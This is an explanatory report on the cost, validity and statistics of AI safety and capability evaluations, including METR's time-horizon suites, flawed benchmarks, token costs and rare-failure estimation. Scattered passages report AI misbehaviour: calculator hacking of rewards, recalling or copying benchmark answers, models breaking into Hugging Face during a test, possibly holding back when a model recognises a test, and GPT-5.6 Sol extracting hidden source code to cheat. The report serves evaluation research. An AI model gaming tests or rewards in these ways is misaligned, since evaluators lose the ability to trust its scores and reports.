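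In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) use a model's internal activations to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. So far they have done this only for small models of up to four layers, and only for the chance that the model outputs one particular token. They show that some existing estimators search for inputs that trigger the event, find none and return an estimate of zero, while another avoids zeros but tends to overestimate. For a safety test, the zero is the more dangerous mistake because a reader could take it for a guarantee. An evaluator with black-box access could not use methods that rely on internal activations.

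Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, extrapolate from the worst queries in a test. A query that has not yet produced a harmful answer still has some probability *q* of doing so. They estimate *q* for every test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *q*), which is higher for riskier queries. At the high end, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate, for example, the score that only one query in 90,000 would exceed.

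The team's misuse forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. That could be enough to warn a developer of trouble, but a factor of ten is a wide margin when deciding whether a rate is acceptable. The line depends on only ten queries, and the team tested it on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of query as in the evaluation and that attackers will not adapt. It does not always save much computing either. In a more realistic version of the experiment, the team sampled at least a million answers, with 100 or more for each of 10,000 queries.

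Williams and colleagues concentrate on making the trials realistic. They take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team repeats the measurement on real traffic to check the predictions. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the categories where both were available. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for the difficult prompts.

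The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Calculator hacking, a form of gaming the training reward, occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations instead of the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Even with realistic prompts, showing that a failure is rare takes many trials. The team set its threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent, and showing that a failure is rarer than that takes around 100,000 conversations in which it never occurs.

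Structured arguments can further reduce the number of trials by combining several pieces of evidence. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, and a separate filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer gets out once in a million attempts. An evaluator could support each figure with about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 6,000 in all, rather than 3 million. But the failures may not be independent, since a disguised request that gets past the model's safeguards may well get past the filter too. Butler and Finelli criticised the same assumption in aviation, where engineers hoped that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. They argued that no feasible experiment could confirm this at the reliability required. It is safer to measure the filter's miss rate only on harmful answers that have already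 got past the model's own safeguards, but the evaluator then has to collect a few thousand of them.

The last option is to keep counting after release, when users supply the trials. A service with a billion queries a day reaches 3 million in under five minutes. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur with some regularity in public use. Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain however developers tested their cars, so they recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Monitoring suits failures that the public can tolerate a few times while the developer fixes them, but it is too late for one that would be catastrophic the first time. It also depends on records of use, which the developer holds. Outsiders can try public collections of chats instead, and Williams and colleagues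 found that one such collection, WildChat, gave weaker but still informative predictions.

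## What it takes to build a test and keep it valid

Every method of counting or forecasting failures needs tasks to run and a reliable way to score the answers. People have to write these, check them and replace them when models become too capable for them. A well-documented example is the task suite of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures how well AI agents do software and research work.

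### Writing the tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the first version of the suite, which had 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from a larger METR collection called HCAST and take people between a minute and 30 hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench, and people are given eight hours for each.

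A task needs instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result. One HCAST task asks for a trading simulation to run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions, so a scorer that measured only speed would reward a fast program that did the wrong thing. METR had a person complete each task at least once to show that it was possible. The people who wrote the shortest tasks did not try them on a model while writing, so that the results would not influence them. They produced 71 tasks and dropped those that more than one person failed.

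METR has also bought tasks from outsiders, and its prices give some idea of how much work writing one takes. *Bounty*, an early call for submissions, offered $20 for an idea and $200 for a full specification. From February 2024, it offered three times the cost of having a person do the task in return for a working version. METR later offered $300 for each hour a professional would need to do the task, which comes to $2,400 for an eight-hour task and $12,000 for a 40-hour one. It has since paused the programme.

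These prices help to explain why tests with long tasks are small. Wei's *Successful language model evals* recommends at least 1,000 examples, because scores on smaller tests fluctuate too much to be useful. When a model gets about half the questions right, the 95 per cent margin of error is 3 percentage points with 1,000 questions, 7.5 with 170 and 15 with 43. At METR's rate, 1,000 eight-hour tasks would cost $2.4 million, excluding the cost of timing people on them.

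### Timing people on the same tasks

METR expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues estimate it by fitting the formula

P(success) = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the time people take on a task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50 per cent. If all the human times were twice too long, the estimated horizon would be twice too long as well, so the measure is only as good as the timing.

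For the first version, METR drew on more than 800 timed human attempts, which took 2,529 hours, or about 15 months of full-time work for one person. RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper, had needed 71 attempts by experts. The people METR timed had an average of about five years' experience. On the longer tasks, they worked in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices so that reviewers could catch cheating.

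METR's job advertisement for this work, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. At those rates, the 2,529 hours would have cost about $250,000 to $630,000.

People succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. For HCAST, METR calculates a task's length from the successful attempts alone, because people sometimes failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who would have needed the most time are the most likely to drop out. It would therefore understate the ability of a model that completes such a task.

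The result also depends on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors several real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark rests on an exceedingly small and biased sample of people. The obvious remedy is to time more people from more varied backgrounds, which would add to an already high cost.

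### Why longer tasks cost more to time

The cost of timing people on a task rises faster than the task's length, because people fail more often at long tasks. Suppose a contractor earns $100 an hour and METR wants three successful attempts at each task. If everyone succeeds, a one-hour task costs $300. An eight-hour task at which half the attempts succeed costs $4,800, and a 40-hour task at which a quarter succeed costs $48,000, 160 times as much as the one-hour task.

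These figures are invented, and they assume that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. But contractors' success rates on METR's longer tasks were often below 50 per cent. The payment scheme contributed, because stuck contractors could earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to another task. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for models and got about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task.

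By January 2026 METR had largely stopped timing people on the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revised suite of 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. In the first version of the suite, it had measured times for 6 of the 14 tasks of that length.

Estimates of this kind come from the length of similar tasks, the task writer's own forecast or informal trial runs. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one task writer explains that they may rest on little evidence. Nobody completed his task under METR's timing conditions, so the main evidence for its length was the hours his playtester reported. He had to recruit the playtester himself, and both earned more if the reported hours were higher. He insists that they were honest but still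 distrusts the estimates.

METR has since tried using a public record in place of paid attempts. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have documented 82 improvements since May 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR calls the figure very uncertain. Using the record was surely cheaper than hiring people to repeat two years of work, but few projects have such a record, and the recorded solutions are public.

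Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update from METR, extends the measurements again. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and the times for these tasks are estimates too. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, which would save a great deal of labour if it worked, but its staff judged none of the designs useful.

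### How often published tests were wrong

Even tests that experts have written and reviewed contain many errors. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to fix each problem with code that passes the tests programmers wrote for the original fix. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to remove the unfair problems. Each of 1,699 problems got three independent reviews, about 5,100 in total, and the 500 problems that remained became SWE-bench Verified.

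OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faults that those reviews had missed. The company audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. OpenAI found serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent of the 138, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. Another tested fixes for three bugs, although the description covered only one.

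OpenAI audited only 138 of the 500 problems, and it chose ones that a strong model often failed, so the error rate of nearly 60 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. Even so, a model that had never seen the answers would have had trouble scoring much above 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, so part of the apparent slowdown in progress may have been due to this limit.

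OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

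In the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a user who had audited the whole set gave a somewhat lower estimate than OpenAI's, judging 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable because their descriptions were ambiguous or their tests too narrow. Much of the gap may arise because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. These made up 4 per cent of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9 per cent by the engineers'. Without them, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23 and 25 per cent.

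Mathematics tests have fared no better than software tests, even though mathematics has clearer right answers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems, written and vetted by mathematicians for the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked all 350, and Epoch released the outcome on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, 42 per cent of the original set.

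METR's suite needed repairs on a similar scale. Between the first version and January 2026, METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed 53, usually because a description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. Excluding 13 changes that affected only the estimated human time, METR removed or redefined about a third of the original tasks. Its estimate rose by 55 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4, mostly because of the new and altered tasks.

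These audits do not give an error rate for benchmarks in general, since people tend to audit tests that already look suspicious. They do show why errors are hard to find early. Weak models fail the sound problems as well as the broken ones, so their scores don't show which problems are broken. Wei stopped using Natural Questions when he found that, if GPT-4 disagreed with the answer key, the key was more likely to be wrong. Finding errors, at least, seems to take less labour as models get stronger. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agents and a supervising researcher found four-fifths as many broken tasks as the engineers did.

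### Keeping the answers secret

A test also stops working if models learn the answers in training. OpenAI began to suspect this had happened with SWE-bench Verified when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the audit had identified as almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

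To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem, changing its approach over 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had a related problem with SWE-bench Pro and dropped the test after some models copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

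Developers usually protect a test by keeping most of its tasks private. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses some of METR's tasks, reports that HCAST has 189 tasks in 78 families, of which METR has released 11 families. Epoch has published 12 FrontierMath problems and keeps the rest private, although OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to part of it.

Secrecy also makes a test's errors harder to find, because outsiders can't check problems they can't see. The faults in FrontierMath's easier tiers, which date from February 2025, remained until June 2026. Hiding the tasks doesn't always stop developers from training for them, either. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could raise a model's score, even unintentionally, by training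 it on similar material without seeing any of the tasks. Wei passes on a suggestion from Chris Manning, a Stanford computer scientist, to publish half of a test and hide the other half, then look for models that do much better on the public half. This makes cheating easier to detect, but someone has to write and check two sets of questions.

### How quickly tests wear out

A test of ability needs some tasks that models can do and some that they can't. When a model can do nearly all of them, its score shows only that its ability is above a certain level. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR had doubled the number of long tasks in its test suite only the month before, but its *Progress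 Report* (2026) for December to February already calls the enlarged suite "nearly saturated".

The SWE-bench tests have worn out at a similar pace. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and 18 months later advised developers to stop using it. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of public tasks that leading models passed rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Errors can also force a revision. FrontierMath's hardest tier had 50 research-level problems when Epoch completed it on 30 June 2025, according to a timeline on systems-analysis.ru. For almost a year 19 of them contained errors, until Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7 in June 2026. Scores from before and after the change may not be directly comparable, so comparing old models with new ones may require retesting the old ones.

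Epoch's pages do not list a price for those problems, but METR's hours allow a partial calculation. METR published its first suite in March 2025 and found the enlarged one nearly saturated about a year later. If the human attempts cost between $250,000 and $630,000, that is $21,000 to $53,000 for each month of useful life. This excludes the cost of writing, checking and repairing the tasks, and the salaries of METR's researchers. But METR carried most of the tasks into the second version, and the easier ones are still useful for testing weaker models.

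Replacement tasks have to be harder, and in some fields the materials for them are expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reports that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to do this responsibly he would have to buy such vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. Each would lose its value for the test once somebody published it, which could happen soon, but keeping it secret would leave everyone who uses the software exposed.

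One leading AI company told Canal not to worry, since its model could search the open internet for new vulnerabilities by itself. That would save the money, but the week before the article appeared, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a safety test.

Some hard tests are easier to build because an existing program can supply the right answers. In MirrorCode, a test from METR and Epoch, an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing its source code. Testers shouldn't need to write an answer key, and the tasks can be very long. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June notes that agents can already complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. To test judgement and strategy, METR used eight open-ended challenges, such as breaking into its own computer systems.

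### Training tasks and shared tests

Building AI systems takes similar labour. In reinforcement learning, a model is rewarded when it succeeds at a task. Newsroom America reports that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers therefore need training tasks with instructions, working environments and scoring programs, much as METR does. They also have to check the scoring, because a model that is rewarded for cheating will learn to cheat.

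Training probably takes many more tasks than testing, so developers may well spend more in total on writing and checking them. But each test task needs more care. Testers may have to time experts on it and hide it from the model, which training tasks don't require. A few bad tasks among thousands may do little harm in training, but in a test with 43 problems, each bad one shifts the score by more than two percentage points.

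A good test can also serve many users. METR produced time horizons for 33 models with its first suite, so the human attempts cost between $8,000 and $19,000 per model. It later reused HCAST tasks to study whether one model can catch another doing something it was not asked to do. *Think Fast* used the published tasks and METR's human times to study how well models perform without writing out their reasoning. None of these projects had to pay for the timing again, and neither do the many papers that use a popular benchmark.

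A benchmark's faults also affect everyone who uses it. Before OpenAI's second audit, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, had switched its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, which CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* described as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. One careful audit can correct a mistake like that for everybody, so it is worth the money even at five engineers per task. But someone still has to pay for it, and the LessWrong user who had already checked all of SWE-bench Pro reported the problems to its maintainers and got no reply.

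## What it costs to run the tests

Many users can share a benchmark, but someone has to pay to run it in full on each new model. This is usually cheap when the test consists of short questions, but testing agents has become so expensive that some groups can't afford to run tests they can download for free.

### What the money buys

Much of the cost of running tests is the charge for tokens. Developers charge one price for each token a model reads (input) and a higher one for each token it writes (output), and prices vary widely between models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists September 2025 prices of $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and $0.10 and $0.40 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. At those prices, a 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs about 5 cents with Opus and 0.03 cents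 with Gemini.

An agent's run costs more because the agent calls the model at every step, and each call usually repeats the whole record so far. Suppose the record grows by 1,000 tokens a step. Over 50 steps the model reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens,

which costs about $19 with Opus before it writes anything. Twice as many steps would mean about four times as much reading. Developers give large discounts on text that a model has recently processed, so the real bill may be much lower, but long runs remain expensive.

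Evaluators can't avoid this cost by asking for the whole answer at once. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 230 tasks that required formal proofs in Lean. The model solved 6 when it had to answer in a single request and 163 when it worked as an agent that could test and revise its proofs.

Agents also need computers to work on. Kapoor and colleagues ran hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. In MLE-bench, a test built from 75 machine-learning competitions, an agent gets a graphics card for 24 hours per competition. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, estimates that renting those cards costs $2,700, about half the price of a full evaluation.

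Grading is cheap when a program can do it, as when Lean checks a proof. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and a language model grades the results against 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face puts the cost at about $8,000 in tokens for the attempts and $1,320 for the grading, or about $9,500 in total with machine costs. With a more expensive model as the judge, the grading alone would cost $16,600, about twice as much as the attempts.

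Repeating a test multiplies all its other costs. Repeats matter because an agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. Hugging Face reports that on τ-bench, a test of customer service, an agent's success rate fell from 60 per cent to 25 per cent when it had to succeed in all eight of eight attempts. Arnal and colleagues found much steadier results. They ran two models three times each on 72 of their 341 tasks, limiting the number because of the cost, and each model got the same result every time on 69 of the 72. Evaluators usually have to pay for some repeats to find out how many a test needs.

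Running the tests takes few people once the software works. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week until Kapoor and colleagues built software that cut the time to hours. But building it was a large engineering project, and they had to repair it when developers changed their systems without warning. They also had to discard one set of costly results after finding that a scaffold had leaked data to the agent. Still, $40,000 paid for more than 20,000 runs. At $100 an hour, the same amount would have paid for only 400 hours of a contractor's time at METR.

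### What full evaluations have cost

That $40,000 is the best-documented cost of testing agents. Kapoor and colleagues tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, making 21,730 runs at an average of $1.84 each. By November 2026, the website for the leaderboard, Princeton University's *HAL*, listed 26,597 runs. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) counts 242 full evaluations costing about $46,000 in total, or $190 each. Ndzomga is also one of HAL's authors and got these figures by adding up the leaderboard's own records, although Hugging Face calls the result an independent reproduction.

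Individual costs vary widely around the averages. A full evaluation on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, with a median of $140. The expensive evaluations did not get the highest scores. One that cost $2,828 scored 28.5 per cent, while the best agent on the leaderboard scored 74.5 per cent for $178. Kapoor and colleagues also found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. Some of the spending was therefore wasted, though an evaluator may have to try several scaffolds to find out which part.

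Arnal and colleagues, mostly at Meta, published AutoformBench in November 2026. They tested nine models on 341 tasks and allowed each run up to $200. The 3,069 runs cost $125,606 at public token prices, or about $41 each, 22 times HAL's average per run.

Unsuccessful runs accounted for 61.8 per cent of that money. A successful run cost about $28 on average and an unsuccessful one about $57. An agent can stop as soon as Lean accepts its proof, but a stuck agent may continue until its budget runs out. If an agent gave up before spending a tenth of the budget, the evaluators told it to keep trying. This makes unsuccessful runs more expensive, but without it a low score might show only that a model gave up too soon.

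The table compares these costs, using Hugging Face's figures except for AutoformBench.

| Benchmark | What one full evaluation includes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service tasks | $0.31 to $180 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | 165 questions needing web research | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
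| PaperBench | 20 papers to replicate | about $9,500 |
| AutoformBench | 341 tasks needing formal proofs | about $14,000 on average |

### The price of ruling out a rare failure

A claim that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs requires 30,000 trials without a failure, which would cost about $55,000 at HAL's average of $1.84 a run. A claim of less than one failure in a million requires 3 million such trials, which would cost about $5.5 million. At AutoformBench's average, the same two sets of trials would cost $1.2 million and $123 million.

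Running three million short questions, at the invented lengths above, would cost about $158,000 with Opus and $900 with Gemini. Testing the same claim can therefore cost very little for a cheap chatbot and be unaffordable for an agent with long tasks. These sums exclude the work of writing enough different tasks and checking what happened in each run.

Running every task eight times to measure reliability would raise HAL's original bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Kapoor and colleagues mostly paid for one run per task, and the Princeton team has since stopped adding new models to the leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability.

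### Cheaper tokens and more expensive tests

Token prices have fallen quickly, but these bills have still grown for the best models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks, in science, mathematics and software. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

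Testing the best models can cost more even as computing gets cheaper, because better models use more tokens. If the price of a unit of computing falls tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much computing, testing the new best model costs ten times as much as testing the old one. Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose.

The estimates for the best models are rough because only five to seven models per benchmark count as the best of their time. The data also leave out the newer agent benchmarks, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as becoming prohibitively expensive. Their distinction still matters for safety testing because someone who wants last year's level of ability can wait for it to get cheaper, but a safety tester usually has to examine the newest model before or soon after release, when it is most expensive to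 run.

### Testing compared with training

These bills are small for a frontier developer. Hugging Face assumes that training a frontier language model costs $50 million to $100 million. A PaperBench evaluation would add at most 0.02 per cent to that cost, and HAL's whole bill for testing nine models, with eight repeats, would add less than 1 per cent. Three million runs at HAL's average price would add between 5 and 11 per cent. Testing would cost more than training only if the developer ran millions of tasks as long as AutoformBench's. Developers presumably pay less than the public price to run their own models, but they also test many unfinished versions.

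With small models, that repeated testing may cost more than the training itself, according to Perlitz and colleagues, whose work Hugging Face summarises. For example, the research group EleutherAI released 16 language models called Pythia and saved each at 154 points during training, which makes 2,464 versions to test.

Hugging Face's most striking example is The Well, a collection of 16 physics and biology datasets for models that simulate physical systems. Training one such model takes 12 hours on an H100, a powerful graphics processor. To evaluate a new design, a researcher trains it on each dataset with five different settings. These 80 training runs take 960 processor-hours and cost about $2,400. Hugging Face concludes that evaluation takes roughly a hundred times as much computing as training. That ratio depends on which runs count as evaluation, since almost all the computing is spent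 on training. Anyone who wanted a working model for every dataset would need at least 16 of those runs anyway, and trying five settings to find a good one is an ordinary part of development. Compared with those 16 runs, the evaluation takes at most five times as much computing.

A test that costs little compared with a developer's budget can still be more than an outside group can afford. According to Hugging Face, one GAIA evaluation can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three attempts each, would cost more than $150,000. Hugging Face argues that money now limits academics, journalists and even government AI safety institutes more than technical ability does. Gundlach and colleagues also say that independent benchmarking has become prohibitively expensive, and link this to the rise of private testing firms, which publish only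 some of what they learn. Even the Princeton team relied on free credits from OpenAI and Google to test those companies' models.

Such shortages support the complaint that testing is short of resources, but they are not evidence that running tests takes a lot of labour, because most of the money pays for computing.

### Shorter benchmarks

Benchmarks with short answers contain a lot of repetition, most of which evaluators can remove. HELM, a collection of 42 such tests from Stanford University, cost up to $10,926 per model in 2022. Perlitz and colleagues found that they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Their method, Flash-HELM, runs a small test on every model first and larger tests only on the leading candidates. Another group cut MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated the full scores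 to within about 2 per cent.

Agent benchmarks don't shrink nearly as well. They often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and each one still requires a full run. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a subset of tasks that works for one set of agents may fail for another.

Ndzomga suggests keeping only the tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents completed. A task that every agent fails doesn't help show which agent is better. One standard measure of how much a task reveals about an agent's ability is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of success. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half and falls below 0.05 when *p* is 5 per cent.

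This filter removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks from seven benchmarks. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks, where 1 means an identical order, and the lowest was 0.87. Keeping only the hardest tasks gave an average of 0.64. Hugging Face's April 2026 survey gives the saving as a factor of 2 to 3.5, although the shares of tasks removed imply 1.8 to 3.3. The filter requires running five to ten agents on the full benchmark first, and a sudden jump in ability can make the selection obsolete. For benchmarks such as The Well, where evaluation means training new models, Hugging Face found no general method of compression.

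### Stopping runs early

A more recent method saves money within each task. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fixed a bug at step 23 but kept testing until step 45. Someone who knew the right answer could have stopped the run at step 23 and recorded a success.

Shi and colleagues trained two small classifiers on more than 21,000 recorded agent runs, one to predict success and the other failure. Both are applied after every step of a new run and use signs such as repeated actions and error messages. When either classifier's confidence is high enough, the software stops the run and records the predicted result. On three benchmarks, this cut the number of steps by 13 to 26 per cent. The predictions were right 89 to 97 per cent of the time. Agents' success rates shifted by one or two percentage points on average, and their rankings hardly changed.

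If these savings multiplied with Ndzomga's, they might at best cut the cost of an agent benchmark by a factor of about 4.5. The actual saving is probably smaller, because the filter keeps the tasks whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

Failures took most of the money on AutoformBench, so stopping runs early could save money, but it could also cut off runs that would later succeed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 101 of its 180 solutions only after the record of its work had grown too long for it to read and the software had replaced that record with a summary. An evaluator who stopped those runs before they succeeded would have seriously underestimated the model.

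Arnal and colleagues offer a simpler way to spend less. They record how much each solution cost, so they can report how many tasks a model solves for any budget up to $200. Another evaluator can set a lower limit and still compare the results fairly with theirs. However, testing with a low limit can understate the danger, because a criminal or a hostile government may be willing to spend more.

### Sharing results

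Evaluators could also save money by sharing results instead of repeating the same runs. Hugging Face says a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each test the same model on the same benchmark, because most publish only a final score that nobody else can build on. The Every Eval Ever project provides a common format for detailed results and tools that convert existing records into it. The Princeton team publishes full transcripts of its runs, encrypted so that automated scrapers can't collect the tasks and put them into training data. Ndzomga's filter and the classifiers in *EarlyEval* both depend on such public records.

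Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the compression methods combined. That is plausible for tests that nobody knows how to compress. For other agent benchmarks, using each result twice would halve the cost, but Ndzomga's filter already does that on most of those he studied. Sharing results can't help with a model that nobody has tested yet, and an auditor whose job is to check a developer's results may have to repeat the runs.

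### Why a ranking does not establish safety

Most of these savings preserve the models' ranking, which is what a customer choosing between them needs. A safety claim, however, is about how a model behaves in absolute terms. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs ranks above one that fails once in 100, but it may still be far too dangerous to release. Ndzomga says his filter is inappropriate for claims about absolute capability, and Shi and colleagues say final published scores should come from complete runs.

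Ndzomga's filter would pick the right winner on AutoformBench but miss nearly all of its lead. The filter would drop the 59 tasks that none of the nine models solved and the 66 that only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved. Dropping those 125 tasks would save more than half the bill. It would also drop the 129 tasks that every model solved, leaving at most 87. On those 87, Astra beat Claude Opus 5 by only 86 to 82, compared with 281 to 211 on the full benchmark. If the tasks had been cyberattacks rather than proofs, the 66 that only the newest model could complete would have mattered most.

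Losing the easy tasks also matters, because a rare failure would be most surprising there. Early stopping has a similar weakness, because an agent might do something harmful after the evaluator stops watching. Its predictions are also wrong in at least 3 per cent of the runs it stops. That error rate hardly affects a ranking but is far too high to support a claim about one failure in 10,000. Cutting a test to 100 questions has the same problem, even if the questions are well chosen, because 100 correct answers can rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent.

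## Reading and judging what a model did, by people and by machines

When a run ends, the evaluator has a transcript and a score, which records only whether a program or another model accepted the result. A model can pass by solving the task or by finding the answer somewhere in the test environment. It can fail because it lacks the ability, because the environment is broken, or because it recognised the test and held back. Somebody has to work out which of these happened. In a small 2025 trial on real software tasks, METR found that an AI agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review.

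### Three time horizons for one model

The most consequential disagreement of this kind so far concerns GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested before its release in June 2026. METR wanted to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

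The time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each row rests on a different guess about what Sol would have done without cheating. METR's usual method assumes that it would have failed, but a capable model may take a shortcut it doesn't need. Counting the cheating runs as successes credits the model with work it never did. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work.

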